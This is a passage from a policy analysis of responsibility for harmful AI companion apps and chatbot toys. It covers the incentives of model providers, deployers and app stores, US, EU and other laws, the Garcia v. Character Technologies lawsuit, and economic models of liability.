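In 2024 MiniMax had a clear conflict of interest in enforcing rules on its own companion apps, Talkie and Xingye. The apps earned $19.5 million of its $30.5 million revenue, or 64%, and three quarters of that came from advertising. If MiniMax had made its characters less possessive and users had stayed half as long, it might have lost much of the advertising income, and it had no outside model provider to require the change.

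But MiniMax had less to lose than its revenue suggests. Its consumer apps cost more to run than they earned in 2024, with a gross margin of −8%, compared with 63% for its API and business services. In the first nine months of 2025, the apps made a small gross profit, about 14% of the company's total. Stricter rules would mainly have reduced MiniMax's growth, which probably mattered a great deal to a company about to sell shares to the public.

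MiniMax now earns more from API and business services than from all its consumer apps combined. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) puts their shares of revenue at 63% and 37%. MiniMax no longer reports Talkie's revenue separately, but if Talkie and Xingye were still earning at their 2025 rate, they would have brought in about $12.5 million in those six months, or 11% of the total. MiniMax could now lose business customers over a Talkie scandal, and those customers are worth more to it than the app, so it has a stronger financial reason to make the app safer than it had in 2024.

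xAI sells companions too, so it could be too strict with other companies' apps as well as too lenient with its own. If it cut off a rival companion app, it would be hard to tell whether it was protecting users or its own sales. Meta publishes Llama but also sells advertising to companion apps, so it can earn money from one that breaks Llama's use policy.

Google provides models and also owns an app store, so it could find some violations of its age rule without reading any chats. It could do this by comparing its Gemini API customers with the developers of companion apps rated "Teen" on Google Play. Enforcing the rule would risk losing API fees and commissions from those apps, but the amounts would be trivial for a company of Google's size.

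In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic chats for adults. OpenAI shelved the plan in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". Engineers also found that models trained on sexual material produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out.

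Age checks were another obstacle. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's system mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so around 12 million of them could have got through. Adult Mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

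### Do large providers profit by tolerating breaches?

Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, argues that the launch of a stricter version for teenagers proves that OpenAI can switch off harmful features and leaves them on for adults because "harms are profitable". The claim about what OpenAI can do is convincing, but the claim about its motive doesn't follow. OpenAI may leave the features on because adults want them and can decide for themselves. The argument is also about ChatGPT, where OpenAI has the customers and collects their subscriptions. OpenAI receives only token fees from a companion app that breaks the rules.

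Those fees are a poor reason for a provider to tolerate breaches. OpenAI's investors saw little upside even in an erotic version of ChatGPT, although ChatGPT has far more users than any companion app. The possible losses are much larger. By March 2026 OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it listed them among its top business risks in a document for investors. These lawsuits concern OpenAI's own product, but they show how expensive a harmful chatbot can become.

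However, low revenue from companion apps also gives providers little reason to look for breaches. A team that monitors these apps protects a tiny part of the business, and its successes go unnoticed. A provider without such a team saves money as long as breaches stay out of the news. A scandal about another company's app may also do less damage than one about ChatGPT, since most users never learn which model an app runs on. Neglect therefore explains the evidence better than greed, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI, though this explanation is weaker for DeepSeek, which relies more on role-play.

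Reviewing every product at sign-up would probably cost a provider more than it earns from companion apps, because it would delay thousands of other customers to catch a few offenders.

A provider could avoid that cost by checking only the biggest companion apps among its existing customers. Even if all of the roughly 34 top-earning apps used its models, one tester could spend three hours on each and finish in under three weeks.

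## Whom does the law hold responsible?

Most American laws on companion chatbots bind the company that offers the chatbot to users, whichever model it runs on. These laws cover a model provider that runs its own chatbot, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but give the provider few duties, if any, for apps that other companies build on its model. A Florida court let a lawsuit against Google proceed over technology behind Character.AI, but the case settled before anyone decided whether Google was liable. The European Union, by contrast, gives model providers duties of their own.

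### California's SB 243

California's first companion law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to the "operator", which LegiScan's *Bill Text* defines as anyone who "makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state". Portola is clearly Tolan's operator. OpenAI supplies the model but doesn't offer the app to users.

The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs, and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) points out that this definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

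SB 243 probably covers many AI toys too. It exempts voice-activated speakers, but only if they don't sustain a relationship and aren't likely to provoke an emotional response. A teddy bear that remembers a child's name and says it missed them would have trouble meeting either condition.

Every operator must have a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the minor that they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

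The extra duties depend on what the operator knows, so an operator that never asks about age has fewer of them.

### Adam's Law

California closed that gap with SB 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Operators must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and most of its duties begin on July 1.

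An operator that keeps minors out has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. One that lets them in has many more duties, including:

- assessing the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot
- publishing a child safety policy
- turning off long-term memory and push notifications by default
- referring children in crisis to help, and either alerting a linked parent or connecting the child to a crisis line if there is an imminent threat of self-harm
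- submitting to independent audits.

The first of these could be demanding for a wrapper, because a change of model might well count as a substantial modification. The deployer would then have to assess a model it didn't train, and might depend on the provider for much of the information it needs.

The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury. The state attorney general can request an audit report for cause but must keep it confidential. According to the bill history on CalMatters (2026), earlier versions of the bill would have sent every report to the attorney general, who would have published an annual summary. Certain public prosecutors, a child who suffers actual harm, and the child's parents can sue operators.

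OpenAI supported the law, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI will have to comply as the operator of ChatGPT, but for a companion app built on GPT-5.1, the app's maker has to comply.

### New York's two laws

New York's first companion law has been in force since November 5, 2025. It requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal users and referring them to a crisis service. Operators must also tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

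The second law is much stricter. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. The text, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lists 12 "unsafe AI companion features" that operators may not provide to minors. Under these rules, a chatbot talking to a minor may not:

- suggest that it is a human or living character, or that it feels human emotions
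- imply that it has a personal relationship with the user
- give personal opinions, make emotional appeals or flatter the user
- ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings
- use personal information that the user gave it more than 12 hours earlier
- encourage the user to keep secrets or withdraw from other people
- produce sexually explicit material.

A companion that begs a 15-year-old not to log off would break at least two of these rules, whereas it is debatable whether most model providers' policies prohibit this. But the law also prohibits harmless things, such as a wizard telling a child that he is frightened of dragons, because he is a fictional character expressing a human emotion. Under this law, Character.AI could hardly offer its usual characters to minors in New York.

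The law covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, so it reaches well beyond companion apps. It exempts research and technical assistants only if they cannot discuss anything else, so ChatGPT is not exempt.

Operators must also use an approved method to check that a user is not a minor before offering these features, and they may not offer them to anyone they know to be a minor. They may accept a user's own statement about age only when the user claims to be a minor. An app would therefore break the law if it acted as a girlfriend to a 30-year-old whose age it had checked only with a tick-box.

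The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, an order to stop, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it. The law doesn't explain how to count violations. If a court counted one violation per affected child, 20 children would be enough for a $500,000 penalty, which is also what losing model access would cost the deployer in the earlier example about whether to obey.

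A separate New York law, also due to take effect on January 1, 2027, covers companions built into social media and gaming platforms. It defines the operator as whoever operates or provides the platform, according to the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026).

### Can a model provider count as an operator?

A model provider probably does not operate a companion app that is an ordinary wrapper, because the provider only sends text to the deployer's server and the deployer offers the companion to users. New York's 2025 law is worded slightly more broadly and covers a company that "operates for or provides an AI companion to a user", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*. A lawyer could argue that a provider operates the companion because its computers generate every reply. But the law defines a companion as a system designed to simulate a relationship, and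 a general-purpose model is not designed mainly for that. The 2026 law drops the words "operates for".

JanitorAI is a harder case because some of its users bring their own API keys. These users contract with DeepSeek or OpenRouter for the model, while JanitorAI supplies the characters and the interface. JanitorAI still looks like the operator because it makes the companion available, but a user could argue that the company they pay for the replies also provides part of the companion.

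Companies that own both the model and the app have less room to deny responsibility. New York's definition of an operator includes affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners, so MiniMax could not easily avoid responsibility for Talkie by pointing to its Singapore subsidiary. Courts must also hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they structured themselves to avoid liability unreasonably and that structure would prevent the state from recovering what it is owed.

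The same law voids contract terms that shift an operator's liability to people in exchange for the use of its products. This clearly protects an app's users, but it probably doesn't void clauses in which deployers agree to cover a model provider's losses, at least where the provider isn't an operator.

### Why a mother sued Google over Character.AI

Product liability law can apply to a supplier that no companion law mentions. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months in intense conversations with the app's characters. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, which neither made nor distributed the app.

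Garcia's case against Google rested on Google's history with Character.AI. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on LaMDA, an early conversational model. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and started Character Technologies. Garcia alleged that the model underlying their app "was invented and initially built at Google".

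Google became involved again in May 2023, when it agreed to supply the company with cloud services and specialised processors. In August 2024 it licensed the company's model in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired both founders. Garcia argued that all this made Google a component-part manufacturer, like a firm that supplies the brakes for another firm's car.

### What the court decided in May 2025

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Google and the other defendants asked the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case, but the court allowed most of the claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough to win, so the court made no finding about what Google had done.

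Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable for harm from a finished product in two ways. Either the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or its maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the product, and the integration created a defect that caused the harm.

The court first rejected a broad version of Garcia's theory. If Character Technologies had merely used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, Google had not supplied a component. Publishing a research paper that a competitor later builds on would therefore not count as supplying a component.

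But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. The court held that this involvement could amount to substantial participation. It contrasted Google's role with that of a company in an earlier case, where designing seats together with a carmaker had not been enough.

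Garcia alleged that the model was defective because its human-like manner led Sewell to read too much into its words. She claimed that Google knew of this danger because its employees had warned about it while studying LaMDA.

That knowledge mattered for a second claim, aiding and abetting. Garcia had to show that Google actually knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product and gave it substantial help. Carelessly failing to notice the defect would not be enough, and neither would providing routine services open to everyone. The court let the claim proceed because Google had allegedly known about the danger and tailored its services to Character Technologies.

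Two other parts of the ruling matter to every company in the chain. The court treated Character.AI as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. It also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. If a later court rules that it is, many claims about what companions say could become much harder to win.

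Google said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called the ruling on component parts historic.

### Would the theory reach an ordinary model provider?

OpenAI's connection with Tolan is closer than Google's was with Character.AI in one respect. Nobody disputes that OpenAI supplies GPT-5.1, the model that writes Tolan's replies, whereas Google denied supplying any part of Character.AI's app. If a model can be a component of an app, GPT-5.1 is a component of Tolan.

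A plaintiff would still have to show that the model was defective or that OpenAI took a substantial part in building it into the app. Selling the same API to anyone with a credit card doesn't look like substantial participation. The case would be stronger if the provider had helped design the product, as OpenAI might under its partnership with Mattel. Even if the provider hadn't helped, a claim that the model itself was defective could succeed, for instance if the model readily encouraged self-harm when given any ordinary character card.

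Alibaba's position is different again. Character.AI downloaded the files for Alibaba's Qwen model, which is a closer connection than using similar technology, but Alibaba may have had no contact with Character.AI. The Florida court did not have to consider a case like this.

The knowledge requirement for aiding and abetting awkwardly favors providers that never look at their customers' products, because they leave much less evidence of what they knew. If PIRG tells a provider that a particular teddy bear discusses sex with children, and the provider keeps supplying the toy's model, a plaintiff has evidence of actual knowledge.

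### The settlement and Character.AI's bankruptcy

Garcia, Character Technologies and Google told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. Families in Colorado, New York and Texas who had brought similar suits over Character.AI settled at about the same time. The companies did not disclose the terms.

The case settled before a jury considered whether Google had supplied a component, whether the app was defective or whether it had caused Sewell's death, and before an appeal court reviewed the judge's reasoning. Other judges can find the May 2025 ruling persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. It holds only that Garcia's allegations were sufficient for the case to continue.

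By October 2026 Character Technologies was in bankruptcy. Forty attorneys general filed a notice in the proceedings on October 14, asking for protections for children and consumers in any sale of the business, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company had voluntarily restricted minors' access to some features, but a buyer could lift those restrictions. The company also held an enormous number of private conversations, including children's, that a buyer might want.

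The bankruptcy shows a practical weakness in laws that bind only deployers. A family with a good claim against a bankrupt company may recover little, so the family's lawyers have a strong reason to look for a solvent supplier to sue.

### Later lawsuits and the federal inquiry

The largest recent cases concern model providers' own chatbots. On October 14, 2026, eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, announced separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults through ChatGPT. OpenAI both trained the model and offered the product, so the courts don't have to divide responsibility between a provider and a deployer.

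There seems to be no public lawsuit against OpenAI, Anthropic or Mistral AI over a companion app or toy that another company built on its model. The suits over Character.AI are the closest examples, but Google's relationship with that company was far from typical.

In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test their companion chatbots, make money from engagement and limit children's use. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Several of the seven companies also sell models to others, but the inquiry focused on chatbots they offer directly to consumers.

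Congress has left most of the lawmaking to the states. Senators introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025 to ban AI companions for minors, but a year later *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI. President Trump has also warned states not to regulate it.

### What must app stores do?

Texas, Utah and California have passed laws that involve app stores in checking users' ages. These laws cover apps in general, so they apply to companion apps without having to define them.

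The Texas law requires app stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys something in it. Industry and student groups challenged it, and a federal judge blocked it in December 2025, just before it was due to take effect. The judge thought it probably violated the First Amendment and compared it to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door. Texas appealed.

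Utah had passed a similar law in March 2025. As passed, it required the stores to begin their main duties in May 2026 and allowed parents to sue from the end of that year.

California's Digital Age Assurance Act requires less of app stores. An operating system must collect the user's age when someone sets up an account. When the user downloads and opens an app, the developer must request a signal that places the user in one of four age groups: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. Eichen and Leong explain that the law then treats the developer as knowing the user's age range.

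Suppose a 14-year-old opens a companion app on an iPhone. Apple's software sends the developer the user's age range, 13 to 15, and from July 2027 Adam's Law requires the developer to apply its protections for children. The model provider doesn't receive the age range unless the developer passes it on.

The signal may not be available when a user opens the companion on a website. Operators must then reasonably determine that the user isn't a minor. California's attorney general has proposed regulations that would allow facial age estimation and identity documents, among other methods, but not a user's own statement. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law also requires age estimation, and Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to satisfy both states.

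### AI toys

California's pause on sales of AI chatbot toys for under-16s is due to start on January 1, 2027. It applies regardless of which model a toy uses, as a retailer's ban would.

Outside California, general companion laws can still apply to toys. New York's 2026 law expressly includes chatbots that communicate through sound. From January, a toy maker would break that law if its talking bear called itself a six-year-old's best friend in New York, because the claim implies a personal relationship.

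### The European Union

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the companies that make models and those that build systems on them. Under the Act, a company that sells a companion app under its own name is a "provider" of an AI system, even if another company made the model. A "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a care home that gives a companion to its residents. Someone who chats with a companion for private reasons is neither a provider nor a deployer.

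Since August 2, 2025, companies that make general-purpose models have had to document those models and give companies that build on them enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. A California deployer might need this information for its risk assessment. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

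Makers of open-weight models with free licences are exempt from most of the documentation duties, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A company that retrains someone else's model can also become a model provider. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at retraining that uses about a third of the computing power used to train the original, and few companion app makers would come close to that.

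The app's maker has its own duties. Since August 2, 2026, it must make sure users know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act has also banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025, including those that exploit people's age or disability. The ban applies only if the system seriously distorts someone's behaviour and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It might cover a companion that persuaded a depressed teenager to stop seeing their friends, but it probably wouldn't cover one that says it will be lonely.

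The EU will also soon give injured people a clearer basis for a claim like Garcia's against Google. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive counts software as a product and medically recognised psychological damage as an injury, and it lets people sue the maker of a defective component as well as the maker of the finished product. A family would still have to show that the model was defective, but would not have to persuade a court that software can be a product. EU countries have to write the directive into their own laws, so the details may differ between them.

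### China, Australia and Britain

China's July 2026 rules on intimacy with minors and emotional dependence apply to the companies that offer companions to the public. A December 2025 draft from China's internet regulator would also have required app stores to check whether a companion app had completed its safety assessment and registration, and to refuse or remove apps that broke the rules.

Australia's eSafety Commissioner can enforce industry codes that have applied to companion chatbots since March 2026. Services must keep children away from sexual content and material that promotes self-harm, and may have to check users' ages. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million. A separate code covers app stores, so the Commissioner can act against both the company behind Talkie and the store that carries it. Another Australian standard requires platforms that distribute AI models to address the risk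 that people will use those models to make child abuse material.

Britain's Online Safety Act covers a companion app only if it is a search engine, a pornography service, or a service on which users share content with one another. Ofcom, the regulator, said in 2024 that the last category includes sites where people can chat with characters that other users have made. Talkie therefore falls within the Act, but a companion with a single built-in character might not. The government announced in February 2026 that it would extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The Act also allows ministers to impose duties on app stores after Ofcom has reported on them.

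### Duties by company

The table shows the main laws as of December 2026. "Deployer" here means the maker of the companion app or toy, including a model provider that offers its own companion.

| Company | Law | Main duty or liability | Who can enforce it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | California SB 243 | Have a self-harm protocol; protect known minors | People harmed by a violation | In force |
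| Deployer | California's Adam's Law | Determine ages or protect everyone; assess risks and undergo audits if minors are allowed | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents | Takes effect January 1, 2027; most duties start July 1 |
| Deployer | New York's 2025 law | Detect suicidal users; disclose that the companion is not human | Attorney general | In force |
| Deployer | New York's 2026 law | Check ages; keep 12 features away from minors | Attorney general | Starts January 1, 2027 |
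| Deployer | EU AI Act | Tell users they are talking to an AI; avoid harmful manipulation | National authorities | In force |
| Toy maker or seller | California's toy pause | Stop selling chatbot toys for under-16s | State authorities | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Model provider | EU AI Act | Document the model; inform companies that build on it | European Commission | In force, with exemptions for some open models |
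| Model provider | EU Product Liability Directive | Pay for harm if the model is a defective component | Injured people | Covers products marketed after December 9, 2026 |
| Model provider | American product liability law | Possibly pay for harm as a component maker | Injured people | No final ruling in the Character.AI cases |
| App store | Texas age-check law | Verify ages; get parents' consent | Texas attorney general | Blocked by a judge in December 2025; Texas appealed |
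| App store and operating system | California's Digital Age Assurance Act | Pass the user's age group to the developer | Attorney general | Starts in 2027 |

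## What are the arguments for making each company responsible?

Scholars of liability often argue that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, a standard from the economics of accidents. For companion apps, which company that is depends on the harm. A deployer can rewrite a manipulative character in minutes, a model provider can train a model to refuse dangerous requests in every app that uses it, and an app store can tell every app on a phone how old the user is. Cases are difficult when the company best able to act is hard to punish or doesn't know about the problem.

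### The cheapest way to prevent a harm

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes this standard from Steven Shavell's 1987 work on accident law. It adds that if several companies can each reduce the harm, each should bear some of the loss, because a company that bears none will invest too little in prevention.

Suppose 300 companion apps use the same model, which sometimes encourages users to starve themselves. If a filter costs each deployer $10,000, filtering all 300 apps costs $3 million. If the provider can fix the model for $500,000, it should be responsible. Now suppose one of the apps instructs its character to beg users not to log off. The deployer should be responsible for that, because it can delete the instruction at no cost, while the provider would have to find it among 300 apps and decide whether it was manipulation or just part of the story.

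A company also has to know enough to act. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that no company in the chain has a complete picture of how the system works, so holding one of them fully responsible makes it liable for things it cannot know about or control. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that risk management suffers when the company responsible for it lacks practical control, and notes that software providers have sometimes pushed this work onto their users.

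*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that researchers who apply the lowest-cost standard to AI tend to favour making developers liable. But one of its examples of a developer is Tesla, which makes both the car and the software that drives it. With companion apps, one company often develops the model and another develops the character, so this finding doesn't settle which of them should be liable.

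### The deployer

The deployer decides how the character behaves, holds the user's account and can change the product for everyone at once. For these reasons, most American companion laws put the main duties on the deployer. Model providers also place responsibility on the deployers who are their customers. OpenAI, for example, said that toy makers must "keep minors safe".

There is good evidence that design choices matter. Common Sense Media found that AI toys create emotional attachment "through deliberate design features". Two of the toys PIRG tested in 2025 sometimes discouraged researchers from leaving when they said they had to go, according to a passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). PIRG also found that some companies had added guardrails to make their toys more suitable for children, but that some worked better than others.

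A deployer like Character.AI can do a lot to prevent harm. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chats with its characters by November 25. It limited them to two hours a day until then and introduced new checks to estimate users' ages. Alibaba could not have done this through the Qwen model that Character.AI downloaded. But Character.AI acted a year after Megan Garcia sued it, so a deployer that can prevent harm may still need outside pressure to do so.

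*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault, describes two arguments for making the deployer pay for everything its AI does wrong, without fully endorsing either. One treats the AI as the deployer's employee, and the other treats it as a product. Under the first, a deployer would have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes, just as a restaurant has to pay if its waiter carelessly spills hot soup on a customer. The comparison with an employee fits the character better than the model, because a restaurant can train its waiters, but a small deployer usually has no say in how the provider trained the model.

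Many deployers are also too small or too far away for a court to punish effectively. A $1 million judgment does little to deter a company that earns $30,000 a year from its app, and the owner can close the company and release the same app under another name. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) shows why this gives deployers less reason to prevent harm. Suppose a $50,000 safety test would prevent $200,000 of expected harm. A deployer would run the test if it had to pay for all the harm, but if it expected to pay for only a tenth, or $20,000, it would save money by skipping the test.

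Supporters of deployer liability can reply that even a foreign deployer depends on companies within a court's reach. If the deployer ignored a judgment, a court or regulator could ask Apple and Google to stop carrying its app. The deployer would still be responsible for the character, and the stores would have to act only after someone else had decided that it broke the law. This approach works much less well for a companion on a website.

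### The model provider

PIRG wants model providers to do more because one provider can affect many products. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together received 88% of spending on model APIs in 2025. If those three companies asked every new customer whether its product was for children, they would reach far more toy makers than a consumer group could by buying toys.

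Instead, R.J. Cross of PIRG told Landymore, AI companies are "leaving child safety up to unvetted third parties and walking away".

But the 88% figure covers all kinds of business software. More than half of the role-play on OpenRouter in late 2025 used open-weight models, so the three companies probably have a much smaller share of companion chats. They see little of the product beyond the text, and often don't know the user's age. If they became much stricter, some deployers would move to a provider with looser rules.

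These objections are strong against making a provider responsible for everything an app does, but weaker against requiring it to act on what it already knows. A provider that receives instructions for a teddy bear character has good reason to ask who will use it, and one that gets a credible complaint can investigate. If the law imposed the same duty on every provider, deployers would gain less by switching providers, though they could still download an open-weight model.

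*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) goes further and proposes making the developer and the deployer jointly liable for some risks of AI that changes in use, such as a system that learns from user data. It also proposes a joint duty to correct unlawful results quickly, which developers could not pass on to deployers or users by contract. This would conflict with terms like SpaceXSI's, which hold business customers liable for everything their users do. But for open models, the paper would make the deployer liable first, because the deployer adapts the model to a particular purpose.

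Exemptions from a provider's duty also need careful drafting. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that turns a general system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider has to help it comply. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the original provider doesn't have to help if it has "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt its system in this way. A similar exemption for companion apps would reward Google for banning products for under-18s, whether or not it enforced the ban.

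### The app store

Meta has campaigned for app stores to check ages, and *Parenting in a Digital World Is Hard. Congress Can Make It Easier* (Davis, 2023) sets out its case. A parent would confirm a teenager's age once, when setting up the phone. The app store would ask the parent to approve each download by anyone under 16. It would also tell the app the user's age, so the app would not need to collect identity documents.

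Davis was writing mainly about social media, but the privacy argument may be stronger for companion apps. A teenager who tries five of them would otherwise have to prove their age to five companies, some of which may have only a few employees and no security team.

Apple and Google reply that the apps are better placed to check ages. Insurance Journal's *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Child Age Check Legislation* (2025) reports that Meta compared an app store to a liquor store that checks its customers' ID. Apple answered that the app store is more like a mall and Meta is the liquor store. A mall doesn't ask for ID at the entrance, because most of its shops sell nothing that requires it. According to Fortune (2025), Apple also objected that everyone would have to hand over sensitive information, such as a passport or credit card, even if they never wanted an age-restricted app.

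Meta and the app store operators each want the rule that gives more of the work to the other. Google called the bills that Meta supported "an effort to offload their own responsibilities to keep kids safe". Insurance Journal, citing three people familiar with the funding, reports that Meta was helping to fund a coalition that campaigned for checks by app stores. A group backed by Apple ran advertisements claiming that pornography companies were behind the bills, a claim the adult industry's main lobby denied.

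Meta and Apple disagree about whether app stores must verify users' ages, but their positions overlap. According to Pluribus News, a Meta representative told South Dakota legislators that age checks by app stores were not a "silver bullet" and that social media companies would still be responsible for protecting young people. Apple was preparing a feature that lets parents share a child's age range with apps. Both companies therefore accept that the phone can supply an age and the app can act on it.

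Age checks in app stores don't cover companions on websites. Davis acknowledges that teenagers move between websites and apps, but Meta's proposal covers downloads. Even a perfect age check would not protect an adult whose companion encourages them to stop seeing their friends.

### The case against strong gatekeepers

A company that can cut off a dangerous app can also use that power against a competitor. Ramzanali and Rajan describe the case of Windsurf, a coding app that relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic, which also sold its own coding tool, gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would end the app's direct access to some Claude models. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some frustrated users left Windsurf for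 its competitors.

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule, modelled on the rules that stop telephone companies from favouring some customers over others. A provider could not unreasonably discriminate between similar customers in price, speed, quality or access, and its own products would count as customers. The provider would also have to publish its policies on refusing service.

Their proposal is about competition, not safety, and allows action against unlawful activity and misuse that creates fraud or security risks. A toy that sexualises children would clearly fall outside its protection, but a legal companion that begs lonely adults to stay is harder to classify. The draft legislation mentions "deceptive" activity, which might cover some manipulation, but a deployer could argue that its character was only expressing affection.

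The rule would be most useful where a provider also sells companions. SpaceXSI could hardly use its ban on competing products to cut off a romantic companion app while offering similar characters in Grok, but Anthropic could probably keep its ban on erotic chats because the ban applies to every customer.

Enforcement can also hurt adults who have done nothing wrong. In February 2023 Replika's maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play from the app. Many users said their companions had become cold or seemed like different people, and moderators of a Replika forum on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention services. In March Luka restored the feature for people who had joined before February 1. A provider or store should consider the distress it may cause users before it cuts off an app used mainly by adults, although that distress is not a reason to leave a dangerous product alone.

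### Card networks

Visa and Mastercard can put pressure on companion websites that the app stores cannot reach. If their rules prohibit a business, its bank or payment processor may stop handling its card payments, and a subscription site could lose most of its income.

Payment companies have influenced what other online shops sell. In July 2025 Valve removed some adult games from its Steam store, saying the games might break the rules of its payment processors and their card networks and banks. Another game store, Itch.io, hid its adult content from search. An Australian campaign group had complained to payment companies about games that depicted rape and incest, but Itch.io also hid games that nobody had accused of this. Mastercard denied evaluating any game or requiring restrictions on game stores.

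Card networks are poorly suited to judging a character's behaviour because they can see who received a payment and how much it was, but not the chats. They also have no leverage over people who pay nothing, like most users of MiniMax's consumer apps. They are better suited to cutting off a website after a court or regulator has found that it broke the law.

### What economic models predict

The lowest-cost standard can fail to account for how companies respond to one another's duties. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this with one provider and one deployer. The provider first chooses how safe to make its AI model. The deployer can then add more safety, and each additional improvement costs more than the last. A safer product earns more revenue, which the two companies share.

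The table works out their simplest example, assuming that the companies split the revenue equally. The units are arbitrary.

| Minimum safety required | Provider's contribution | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the deployer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50 from the provider and 1.00 from the deployer | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

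In the second row, the provider contributes nothing because the deployer must reach 0.49 anyway. The deployer does all the work for almost no profit, and the product is slightly less safe than with no rule. When both companies have duties, each can rely on the other to do its part, and both earn more.

This result doesn't easily apply to companion apps. It assumes that safer products earn more, whereas a companion that lets people leave may earn less. It also assumes strict penalties, but a deployer that expects to escape punishment might ignore the rule. OpenAI sells the same models to many other businesses, so a law on companion apps would give it little reason to cut its safety training. The danger of such cuts is more realistic for a company that makes a model specifically for role-play.

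*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider with several competing deployers and finds no such backfiring. The provider's safety training helps every deployer, but the fees it negotiates don't fully reward it for that benefit, so it may do too little. This supports PIRG's view that providers should do more. Tsoy also finds that total investment in safety is generally lower when deployers use an open-weight model, because each deployer's safety work helps only that deployer.

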